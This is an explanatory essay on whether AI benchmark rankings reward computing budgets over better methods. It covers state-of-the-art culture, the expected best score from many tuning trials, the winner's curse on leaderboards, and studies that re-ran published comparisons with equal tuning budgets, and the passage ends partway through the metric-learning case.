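# Do AI Benchmarks Favour Groups with More Computing Power?

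## The claim and the terms it uses

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, and much of the progress they report in AI consists of benchmark scores. Many of these scores rise when developers use more compute, meaning the amount of calculation, which can be measured in arithmetic operations, hours on graphics processors (GPUs), tokens of text or dollars. Since about 2019, critics have argued that this gives richer groups an advantage that has little to do with better ideas. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) states the claim in its current form, that a high ranking often reflects a group's resources at least as much as its ingenuity. It is a philosophical paper that applies Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression to AI research, and it supports this claim by citing earlier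 work, without collecting new data.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the state of the art

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the basic method on a page about the science of benchmarks. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the models by their results on the test set. Most developers also set aside a validation set to compare versions of their own model before trying the best one on the test set.

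GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, is a typical case. When its creators first tested neural networks on it, none scored above 69 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019). In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model that scored 80.5.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses "leaderboard" for any ranking of models by their performance on a shared benchmark. The top entry is the state of the art, or SOTA. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in practice, a system is state of the art if its accuracy on some benchmark is higher than that of any previously reported system. This definition sets no minimum margin and does not mention cost.

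### What a new best score brings

A new best score makes a paper easier to get accepted. Reviewers have many papers to read and little time, and The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* lists "No SOTA results" among the shortcuts they use to reject one. (SOTA means state of the art, and NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) Authors respond by claiming such scores. Oh (2026), in *Position*, counted abstracts at major AI conferences and found that the share claiming state-of-the-art performance often exceeded 30%. Oh also found that the lead behind such a claim can be very small. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of three checks: that the gap was large relative to the variation between tasks, that the leader won on most tasks, and that it still led after a few datasets were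 removed.

Companies now announce most of their results in blog posts and press releases, without peer review. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% of which were used by only one developer. Companies therefore have considerable freedom to choose the tests on which their products look best. According to Branford and Kraft, a company with a top score can expect downloads, citations and the trust of institutions.

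The link to grants is less direct. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) describes a "rich get richer" cycle in which funders favour groups with past accomplishments. Those accomplishments presumably include top benchmark scores, but the paper does not measure how much weight funders give them.

### Where compute enters a score

Schwartz and colleagues offer a simple formula for the cost of producing a result $R$:

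$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

Here $E$ is the computation needed to process one example, $D$ is the size of the training set, and $H$ is the number of experiments the developers run while tuning. Doubling any one of them doubles the total computation.

A larger model raises $E$, and more training text raises $D$. BERT's largest version has about 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and Google trained it on 64 of its TPU chips for four days. XLNet, which overtook BERT in 2019, was trained on about ten times as much text and used 512 chips for two and a half days, or five times as many chip-days. Developers can also use extra compute in other ways. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) asks whether a developer given four times the compute should build a bigger model, train for longer, or train several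 models and combine their answers.

$H$ is harder for an outsider to see. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust. They usually find good values by trying many. One complete training run with one choice of settings is a trial, and the number of trials, or the compute they consume, is the tuning budget. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs from one of their own projects, a language-analysis model whose paper won a best-paper award in 2018. Training the model once cost $52–175 at cloud prices. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days, enough to keep about 60 GPUs busy throughout, and cost $103,000–350,000, about two thousand times as much as one run of the finished model.

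Developers also repeat runs with the same settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights or the order of the data. Different seeds give slightly different scores. Repeating runs is good practice if the developers report the average. If they report only the best run, the expected best score rises with the number of runs even though the method stays the same.

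The formula leaves out test-time compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, including any longer reasoning, repeated attempts or use of tools. For most systems in 2019, this was small compared with the computing used in training. One exception was the strongest version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs to play a single game, at a cost of more than $1,000 an hour. Test-time compute now matters for language models too. Google's Gemini 3 DeepThink scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. According to the newsletter Signal to Noise, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the score reflects how much computing the system was given to answer. Brown works for a competitor, but the same point applies to OpenAI's own models.

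Brown also points out that running the test can itself be expensive. A careful evaluation can take dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. Thirty queries on each of three hundred problems is nine thousand queries, which would cost $9 billion at $1 million of compute per query. Nobody pays this, so nobody has measured what current models can do with that much compute per query.

### A better system and a better reported number

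Some of this spending produces a better system, while the rest only raises the reported score. BERT, for example, came in several sizes, and the larger versions tended to score higher. Anyone who downloads the large version gets the extra accuracy, both on the benchmark and on similar tasks.

An example of the other kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the votes of people comparing two anonymous answers. In early 2025 Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there, reported that Meta had tested as many as 27 private models on the site in one month. The site did not require developers to publish every result, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Testing many versions and publishing only the best result is selective reporting. Votes are noisy, so the best of 27 versions will usually lead partly by luck,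 and that part of the lead does not benefit customers. A team that trains one model with twenty seeds and reports only the highest test score is also reporting selectively.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the gain would remain if someone else ran the system again on fresh questions. The gain from a larger model usually would, and so would the gain from longer reasoning if the second run allowed as much of it. Any part of the score that came from a lucky random seed would disappear.

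Hyperparameter search falls somewhere in between. A well-tuned model is better for the person who uses it. But if one team gives its new method 500 trials and the older method five, the results in its paper reflect the difference in budget as much as the difference in method. The remedy is a matched budget, which gives every system the same amount of compute.

### The critiques of 2019 and 2020

The worry took its present shape among language researchers within a few weeks in the summer of 2019. In June, Strubell and colleagues set out to estimate energy use, and the costs they found led them to the question of access. One of their examples was a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of network designs. It raised the best score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, the standard scale, for at least $150,000 of compute. They argued that such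 costs keep people from carrying out good ideas, and they asked governments to fund shared computing centres for academics. Their estimate that the search emitted as much carbon as about five cars over their lifetimes assumes that it ran on GPUs, for $943,000 or more. They also priced the search on TPUs, at $44,000–147,000, so the emissions on that hardware were probably much lower too.

In July Schwartz and colleagues named the practice Red AI, which they defined as research that pursues state-of-the-art accuracy through massive computing power, "essentially 'buying' stronger results". They defined Green AI as research that finds new results without increasing the computation required. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75–90% aimed at accuracy, depending on the conference, while few papers at the two more experimental conferences aimed at efficiency. They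 said that much expensive research had pushed the field forward, but they wanted authors to publish its price alongside the score. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review with the same title as their paper, still treats their definition as the standard one. In the same summer as Schwartz's paper, the computational linguist Anna Rogers argued in a blog post that "more data & compute = SOTA" is not research news. Her main complaint, as *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) summarises it, was that models are ranked only by their task scores, without regard to the data, compute or training time used.

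The following year, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expressed the complaint in economic terms. They modelled a leaderboard as a consumer whose satisfaction depends only on a model's rank. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but a model is less useful to them if it is large, slow or uses a lot of electricity. A leaderboard rewards a gain only when it changes the ranking, and it ignores these drawbacks. Suppose an old method reaches 78% on some task and the leader 92%. A light model at 85% might suit many users very well, but it would not take first place, so developers have little incentive to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky admitted that people build efficient models anyway, such as DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. They proposed that leaderboards require developers to report size, delay and electricity use, so that a poorly funded group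 could at least compete on efficiency.

### The argument in three steps

Put together, these critiques amount to the following argument:

1. Spending more compute raises benchmark scores.
2. Published scores seldom show how much the developers spent.
3. Smaller groups therefore cannot reach, or cannot publish, top results.

On the first step, Schwartz and colleagues themselves describe the return on a larger model as logarithmic at best. The score is roughly $s = a + b \log_{10} C$, where $C$ is compute and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given benchmark. Ten times the compute adds $b$ points, whatever the starting budget, and a group with a hundredth of its rival's compute trails by $2b$. Diminishing returns protect smaller groups if good ideas typically add much more than $b$ points. But a result can be SOTA by any margin, so $b$ matters relative to the gap between neighbouring entries,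 which can be tiny near the top of a leaderboard. Evidence against this step would be scores that stayed flat as budgets grew with the method held fixed, or a ranking of methods that did not change once every method had a matched budget.

*Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) provides early evidence for the second step. It lists what researchers should report about their experiments and checks fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference against that list. None reported every item, though the standard is strict and practice has changed since. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, two organisations that compare commercial models, now track cost and speed as well as capability, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* reproduces a leaderboard for DeepSWE, a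 programming benchmark, that plots each model's score against its average cost per task at several levels of effort. Such reporting weakens the second step for test-time compute but not for tuning, because the cost per task covers one use of the finished model and not the trials or discarded variants behind it. Routine disclosure of tuning budgets would be evidence against the second step for tuning as well.

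The third step does not follow from the other two, despite the "therefore". A group that cannot afford the winning system is shut out whether or not the winner publishes what it spent. Hidden spending does separate harm, because reviewers who cannot see the budgets cannot allow for them or give credit to a cheap method that comes close. The step also needs evidence about who takes part, which is hard to interpret. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) documents a compute divide, a gap in computing resources between large companies and other research groups, along with a fall in the academic share of the largest models. But it also lists other differences, such as that companies have more engineers who can run large clusters, and that academics often prefer a wider range of questions to small gains on a well-explored one. If universities were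 just as scarce in contests where everyone had the same budget, compute would be a poor explanation for their absence. It would also count against this step if small groups often reached the top by adapting models that companies release for free, or if reviewers accepted papers without a top score as readily as papers with one.

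## Why the best of many attempts scores higher

A group that reports only its best trial can expect a higher score if it runs more trials, even if its method stays the same. If we know how much scores vary from trial to trial, we can use probability theory to calculate the expected gain.

### From one trial to the best of n

We can treat each trial as a random draw. A group picks a random seed and random hyperparameters from some range, trains the model and gets a validation score $V$. After $n$ independent trials it has the scores $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and keeps the largest, $V_n^*$.

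It is easiest to start with the chance that the best score is low. The best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are at most $v$. The trials are independent, so their chances multiply:

$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n$$

Suppose one setting in ten reaches 80 points on some benchmark. A single trial falls short of 80 with probability 0.9. The probability that every trial falls short is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for five trials and $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ for fifty. So a group with five trials has a 41% chance of reporting 80 or more, and a group with fifty has a 99.5% chance.

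The average takes one more step. The chance that the best score is exactly $v$ is the chance that it is at most $v$, minus the chance that it is below $v$. Multiplying each possible score by its chance and adding up gives the expected best score:

$$E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left[ P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right]$$

Card and colleagues call this quantity expected validation performance and proposed that researchers report it. With one trial it equals the average score, and it never falls as $n$ grows.

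### Two groups with the same method

Suppose two groups use the same method on the same benchmark. Each trial's score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 1 point. One group has enough computing power for 5 trials and the other for 100.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the best of 5 normal draws as 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 100 as 2.51. So the small group reports about 81.2 and the large group about 82.5. The larger budget alone adds about 1.3 points, and a reader who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that the large group had the better method. The large group's result also varies less. By a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the standard deviation of the best score is about 0.67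 points with 5 trials and 0.43 with 100.

The groups ran 105 trials in total, all drawn from the same distribution, so each trial is equally likely to score highest. The large group ran 100 of them, so its chance of getting the top score is 100/105, or about 95%, ignoring ties.

If the small group had a better method that added $d$ points to every trial, the two expected bests would be equal when $d = 2.51 - 1.16$, or about 1.3 points. The small group's average trial would then beat about 91% of the large group's trials, yet the two groups would report the same score on average. If the method added 1 point, the small group would still report the lower score about two times in three.

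All these figures scale with the standard deviation. If it were only 0.2 points across trials, the larger budget would add about 0.27 points to the best score, and an improvement of that size would be enough to offset the advantage.

### Diminishing returns

The table shows how far the best of $n$ normal draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. The values for $n$ up to 200 come from the same lookup table, and those for larger $n$ come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

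| Trials | Expected best, above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Five trials gain 1.16 standard deviations. Gaining twice as much takes 61 trials, and three times as much takes well over 2,000.

Two things slow the growth. After $k$ trials, the chance that the next one sets a new record is only $1/(k+1)$. And when a new record does come, it usually beats the old one by less, because scores far above the mean are so rare. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, express the average gain from trial $k+1$ as

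$$\int_0^1 F(w)^k \, (1 - F(w)) \, dw$$

where $F(w)$ is the chance that one trial scores $w$ or less. The first factor is the chance that all $k$ trials so far scored at most $w$, and the second is the chance that the next one scores more. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 101st trial adds about 0.004 points on average. Navon and Bronstein wanted a rule for when to stop tuning, and they show how to estimate the gain from the scores a group already has. Their guarantee is loose, though. After 100 trials it still allows an error larger than the whole accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

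For very large $n$ the expected best grows like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which many textbooks and papers use as an approximation. The formula has the right shape but is too high, giving 2.80 instead of the exact 2.25 at 50 trials and 5.26 instead of 4.86 at a million. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless $n$ is "fantastically large". Each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before, so the returns on repeated trials diminish faster than the logarithmic returns on a larger model.

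*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice for programs that learn to control simulated machines. Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25–50 trials, although the score kept rising throughout the search. This is roughly what a bell curve predicts, with 50 trials bringing 82% of the gain that 200 would.

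Because of diminishing returns, the large group's advantage shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.8 if both budgets in the example grow a hundredfold, to 500 and 10,000 trials. The smaller group then needs less of an improvement in method to catch up. But if the methods are equally good, the large group still has a 95% chance of ranking higher on the leaderboard, because it runs 10,000 of the 10,500 trials. That chance depends on the ratio of the budgets, which hasn't changed.

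### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

Real scores have a neater ceiling than the bell curve, and their distribution is often lopsided. This can change the size of the advantage a great deal. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, use the case in which every score between a lowest value $a$ and a highest value $b$ is equally likely. The expected best of $n$ is then

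$$\frac{nb + a}{n + 1}$$

so the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to $1/(n+1)$, and a modest budget gets most of the way there.

Scores can be skewed in either direction. On some tasks most settings work about equally well and a few fail badly, which gives the distribution a long lower tail, while on others most are mediocre and a few are excellent, which gives it a long upper tail. The next table models the upper tail with the exponential distribution, a standard lopsided curve, and the lower tail with its mirror image. The standard deviation of a single trial is 1 point in every row.

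| Shape of the scores | Best of 5, above the mean | Best of 100, above the mean | Advantage of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.16 | 2.51 | 1.34 |
| Equally likely between two limits | 1.15 | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| Long lower tail | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Long upper tail | 1.28 | 4.19 | 2.90 |

The advantage ranges from 0.19 to 2.90 points although the standard deviation is the same. A mean and a standard deviation are therefore not enough for a paper's readers to work out how much a larger budget would have added. The group with 100 trials still wins 95% of the time in every row, because each of the 105 trials is equally likely to be the best whatever the shape of the distribution.

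Some evidence suggests that ordinary searches reach a point, at practical budgets, where more computing power brings little improvement. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared three search methods on several tasks, found that all of them optimised the typical search spaces well, and concluded that larger budgets would not make the results any less variable. It expected neural architecture search to be an exception, since the space of possible designs is far more complex. Searches of this kind also use the most computing power.

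### Estimating the curve from one search

In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance. Card and colleagues estimate it from trials that the group has run anyway. Suppose the group has run $B$ trials, and write its scores in rising order as $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(B)}$. The estimator replaces the unknown chance that a trial scores at most $v$ with the fraction of the $B$ trials that did:

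$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)} \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

A group can publish the whole curve from $n = 1$ to $n = B$ without using extra compute, and a reader with a smaller budget can look up what to expect from the same method.

For example, if three trials score 70, 72 and 77, the weights on those scores for a budget of two trials are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The estimated expected best score is then 74.6.

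*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless all the scores are the same. In the example, the formula averages over every way of drawing two of the three scores with replacement, including drawing the 70 twice, and a repeated draw adds nothing to the maximum. Tang and colleagues average only over sets of different trials. The three possible pairs have best scores of 72, 77 and 77, which average 75.3. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

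To test how much the bias matters, they also fitted smooth distributions to the scores of real neural networks, so that they knew the true curve, and simulated searches by drawing scores from those distributions. In one case, with 25 trials per search, the average estimate from the first formula ranked a simple network above an LSTM, a network that processes text in order, at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, though the LSTM was actually better. Researchers often put confidence intervals around such estimates, but by a budget of 20 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time.

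Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who had proposed the original formula, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their estimator was biased but pointed out that an estimator can be right on average and still be far off in any one search. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied the most, and the original formula had the smallest average squared error. A third estimator, which they introduced for the comparison, varied the least but had the largest bias.

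They then ran 100 real trials for each of two models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear model. The neural network was better on the full data. In smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials per model, the unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of model more often than either of the biased ones. This may be because the unbiased estimate can depend entirely on one trial. With the three scores above and a budget of three trials, it is the highest score, 77, while the original formula gives weight to all three scores and produces 75.4.

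Dodge and colleagues recommend the original formula. Their argument is reasonable for choosing between two models, because a bias that affects both about equally does little harm. But the bias is unequal when one model's scores vary more than the other's, which is probably what went wrong in the LSTM example. Dodge and colleagues also tested only one pair of models, at a budget equal to the number of trials run. The estimators nearly agree at 100 trials, so the choice between them matters mostly to groups that can run only 20 or 30.

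Neither formula can extrapolate beyond the number of trials a group has run. A group with 100 trials can work out what it would have reported with 5, but a group with 5 cannot work out what it would have reached with 100. Correcting a comparison for unequal budgets therefore depends on the group with more trials publishing them.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Many groups instead adjust settings by hand or use adaptive search, such as Bayesian optimisation, in which a program chooses each new setting based on the scores so far. In these cases the chances no longer multiply, and the 100/105 argument fails too. Adaptive search may find good settings sooner, which could help a group with few trials, but a group with many trials has more results to learn from. The formula can't be used to work out which effect is larger. Card and colleagues add that results from manual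 tuning are the hardest to reproduce, because different people make different decisions.

### The winner's curse

The best of many trials may score highest because its model is better, but luck also affects scores because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. A model that is right 80% of the time will average 80% on 500-question tests, but its score on any one test will vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Choosing the highest score favours lucky models, so the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

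Møllersen and Holsbø illustrate this effect with a contest to predict coin flips. Nobody can do better than 50% in the long run. The chance that a given entrant gets at least 18 of 20 flips right is 0.0002. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does so is 0.18, and if one did, the organisers might believe that somebody had found a way to predict coin flips.

They repeated the exercise with 1,000 simulated classifiers, all with a true accuracy of exactly 90%. The best of them scored 90.96% on average on 10,000 test examples, 91.73% on 3,000 and 92.94% on 1,000. Cutting the test set to a tenth roughly tripled the overstatement. The number of classifiers mattered less. On 3,000 examples, going from 100 classifiers to 5,000 raised the average best score from 91.35% to 91.96%. The overstatement was smaller when the classifiers made similar mistakes, as competing models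 often do, because similar models tend to be lucky on the same questions.

This makes it hard to notice a new classifier that is better. Møllersen and Holsbø added one with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, which by the usual standards is significantly better than 90%. It had only a 10% chance of matching the average best score of the thousand worse classifiers.

The standard protection is a separate validation set. The winner's validation score is still too high, but its test score is not, because the test questions played no part in the choice. A larger budget can then raise the test score only by finding a better model, which it does not always do. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, looking for searches that had replaced a good model with one that scored higher in validation but worse on the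 test set. About 60% of searches showed no such loss. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. These shares exclude searches that never improved much on the first configuration, and they varied widely between studies. The problem was worst with small datasets.

The protection fails if a group uses the test set itself to choose its best attempt. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a comparison in which Orcetra, a tool that tries out many models automatically, reported its best score on the test data. The tool evaluated about 40 candidates in a nominal 60 seconds. The typical test set had 6,000 rows, so chance gave each score a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. Using the $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ approximation, the paper estimates that the reported score could be up to 1.5 points too high. The exact value for 40 normal draws would be 1.2 points. On 78% of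 the datasets, Orcetra and its best competitor were separated by less than the predicted overstatement. The paper treats its estimate as an upper limit, not as proof that the tool's lead was an artefact. It also notes that the error grows with the time budget, since more time means more candidates. A tool with this flaw therefore appears to benefit more from compute than it does.

A clean test set does not remove the winner's curse from a leaderboard, because the leaderboard ranks many models by their scores on the same questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the curse on 14 language-model benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks, ranking the models again, and measuring how much each winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. The estimates ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on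 a 50-task part of LiveBench. To check the method, the paper chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores were 2.38 points too high on average before correcting for the estimated curse and 0.73 points too high afterwards.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is overstated by 0.9 points. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the overstatement would take about four times as many tasks.

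The overstatement depends on how many models compete, regardless of who made them. It favours a richer group when that group enters more models than others do, as companies have done with private variants on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues do not correct for such selective reporting, so its effect would add to the figures above.

### The spread and the number of trials

The size of the advantage depends on how widely scores vary between trials and how many trials each group runs, and probability theory can't determine either. If the standard deviation between trials is 0.1 points, the best of 100 trials scores on average 0.13 points higher than the best of 5. If it is 2 points, the gap is 2.7 points. Only experiments can show how large the standard deviation is, and it depends on whether the trials vary the random seed or the hyperparameters.

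The number of trials is just as uncertain, because a group with more compute does not always run more of them. A company that spends its whole budget on one enormous model has run one trial at that size, while a university group with a small model may run several hundred. Card and colleagues note that people who know a model well also search a narrower range of settings, and that there is often no way to measure how much searching this avoids. Only 10% of the fifty published papers they checked gave the number of trials.

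## Experiments that vary or equalise the tuning budget

Researchers can measure the effect of tuning by searching for the best settings for each of several methods and seeing which method leads after 5 trials, 50 trials or a week of computing. They can also repeat a published comparison with the same tuning budget for every method.

### Budgets that change the winner

Card and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method working from word counts, with a small neural network at sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Each method got 50 trials with random hyperparameters. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, and the network had the higher one with more. After all 50 trials, the network's best accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. Two careful researchers with budgets of 5 and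 50 trials could therefore recommend different methods.

Their next comparison measured the budget in time and tested word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. GloVe gives each word one fixed list, while ELMo uses a pretrained network to produce lists that depend on the rest of the sentence. Developers can freeze that network or fine-tune it by training it further on their own task, which takes longer. With less than two hours of search, enough for about four trials, GloVe alone had the best expected score. Frozen ELMo was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo was best with ten days. Matthew Peters and colleagues had earlier concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it, but Card and colleagues found this only for the middle range of budgets.

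They also estimated the tuning budget needed to match published scores. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared four models and found that its own, DGEM, was the best. Random search needed about 2 trials to match the reported score of the simplest baseline and about 20 to match DGEM's. With a large budget, every model scored well above its published score, and the three neural models ended up close together. DGEM's lead was therefore probably due in part to extra tuning.

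The other case was BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Matching its published score took 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. The original paper did not mention any search. The BiDAF team may have used much less computing time, since they probably tuned by hand and knew from experience which settings to try. But a group without that experience would need roughly 18 GPU-days to reach the score, and a reader of the paper would have expected to need one run of about eight hours.

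Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, studied optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They ran many random trials of each optimizer on nine tasks, mostly with images and text, and then drew random subsets of the trials to simulate smaller searches. Adam, a popular optimizer, has four main hyperparameters, of which the learning rate matters most. On the classification tasks, with budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate and leaving the other three at their defaults gave better average results than tuning all four. With larger budgets, tuning all four gave better average results on three of the datasets.

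In short searches, the older method, stochastic gradient descent, scored about 20% below Adam with only its learning rate tuned. In long searches, it scored 10% below. On two tasks, versions of stochastic gradient descent became the most likely winner once the search was long enough. Across all nine tasks taken together, however, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget, so the budget changed the overall ranking only below first place.

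A group that can run only five trials loses little by choosing a method with one important hyperparameter. Ease of tuning is most valuable to groups with the least compute, but a benchmark that reports only each method's best score does not measure it.

### Published gains after equal tuning

In a typical machine-learning paper, researchers spend months tuning their new method but run older methods with default settings or copy their scores from earlier papers. Between 2017 and 2020, four teams repeated comparisons of this kind and gave every method the same amount of tuning.

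*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two networks from 2016, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search. Both newer networks also process text in order, and both had better published scores than the LSTM. Melis and colleagues gave each model the same number of parameters and tuned it with Vizier, Google's automatic tuning service, until the scores stopped improving. This took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

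The table shows their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, measured in perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that predicting the next word is as hard for the model as picking one of 60 equally likely words.

| Model | Best published score at a similar size | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

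The newer designs had led the LSTM by 3.6 and 5.0 points, but after equal tuning they trailed it by 3.9 and 1.4. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new random seeds and judged that a gap of 1.0 was larger than chance would explain. The LSTM led by more on a second dataset, WikiText-2, and tied with the RHN on a third, Enwik8.

The experiment also showed how much a score can depend on which dataset is used for tuning. Earlier researchers had often reused settings tuned on the Penn Treebank for WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with an LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning on WikiText-2 itself lowered it to 65.9, a bigger change than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned their own model well, which is almost unavoidable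 during development.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. All seven used the same network architecture, and each was tested with 100 random settings on each of four image datasets. They scored the versions by the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how far the generated images are from real ones, so a lower score is better.

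Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any later version consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the first GAN paper. Later versions did slightly better in their results than this suggests. A version called WGAN had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, although the gap was tiny on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, where lower is better) and large only on faces (41.3 against 55.0) and clothing. A successor to WGAN was the best of the seven versions on faces and the worst on digits, so a paper's ranking could depend heavily on which datasets it used. In simulated searches, a weaker version with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget, and when all the budgets were small, no comparison was statistically reliable. The researchers warned that larger networks and harder images might separate the versions more clearly.

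Neural architecture search was the kind of tuning that used the most computing power at the time. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether the elaborate search methods beat random search. DARTS, a leading method, had a published perplexity of 55.7 on the Penn Treebank, against 59.4 for random search. Both had used about two GPU-days, but the random search had trained only eight designs, each in full. Li and Talwalkar used random search with early stopping, which trains many designs briefly and gives more training only to the best quarter at each stage. In the same two GPU-days it tried more than 300 designs and reached 56.4. Their own run of DARTS reached 55.9, so its lead over random search fell from 3.7 points to 0.5.

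On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, DARTS's lead over random search in error rate fell from 0.53 percentage points to 0.25. Li and Talwalkar's random search used nine GPU-days, compared with four for the earlier one, and their run of DARTS used ten. The first generation of architecture searches had used 2,000 to 3,150 GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and reached error rates of about 2.6%. A second version of random search, in which all the candidate designs share one set of weights, reached 2.85% with about ten. The comparison is rough because the searches covered different sets of designs, but the first-generation searches used a few hundred times as much compute for an error rate about a quarter of a percentage point lower.

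Li and Talwalkar's best result, from the version with shared weights, was a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, a record for architecture search. When they repeated the whole search with new seeds, they got 56.5, which was worse than DARTS.

Metric learning had the largest claimed gains of the four fields. A metric-learning system places similar images close together so that, for example, a search for one car finds others of the same model. The loss is the formula that measures how far the system is from that goal during training. Recent papers often reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-ran 13 losses with the same network and image processing, tuned each with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation on separate validation data, and averaged ten final runs.

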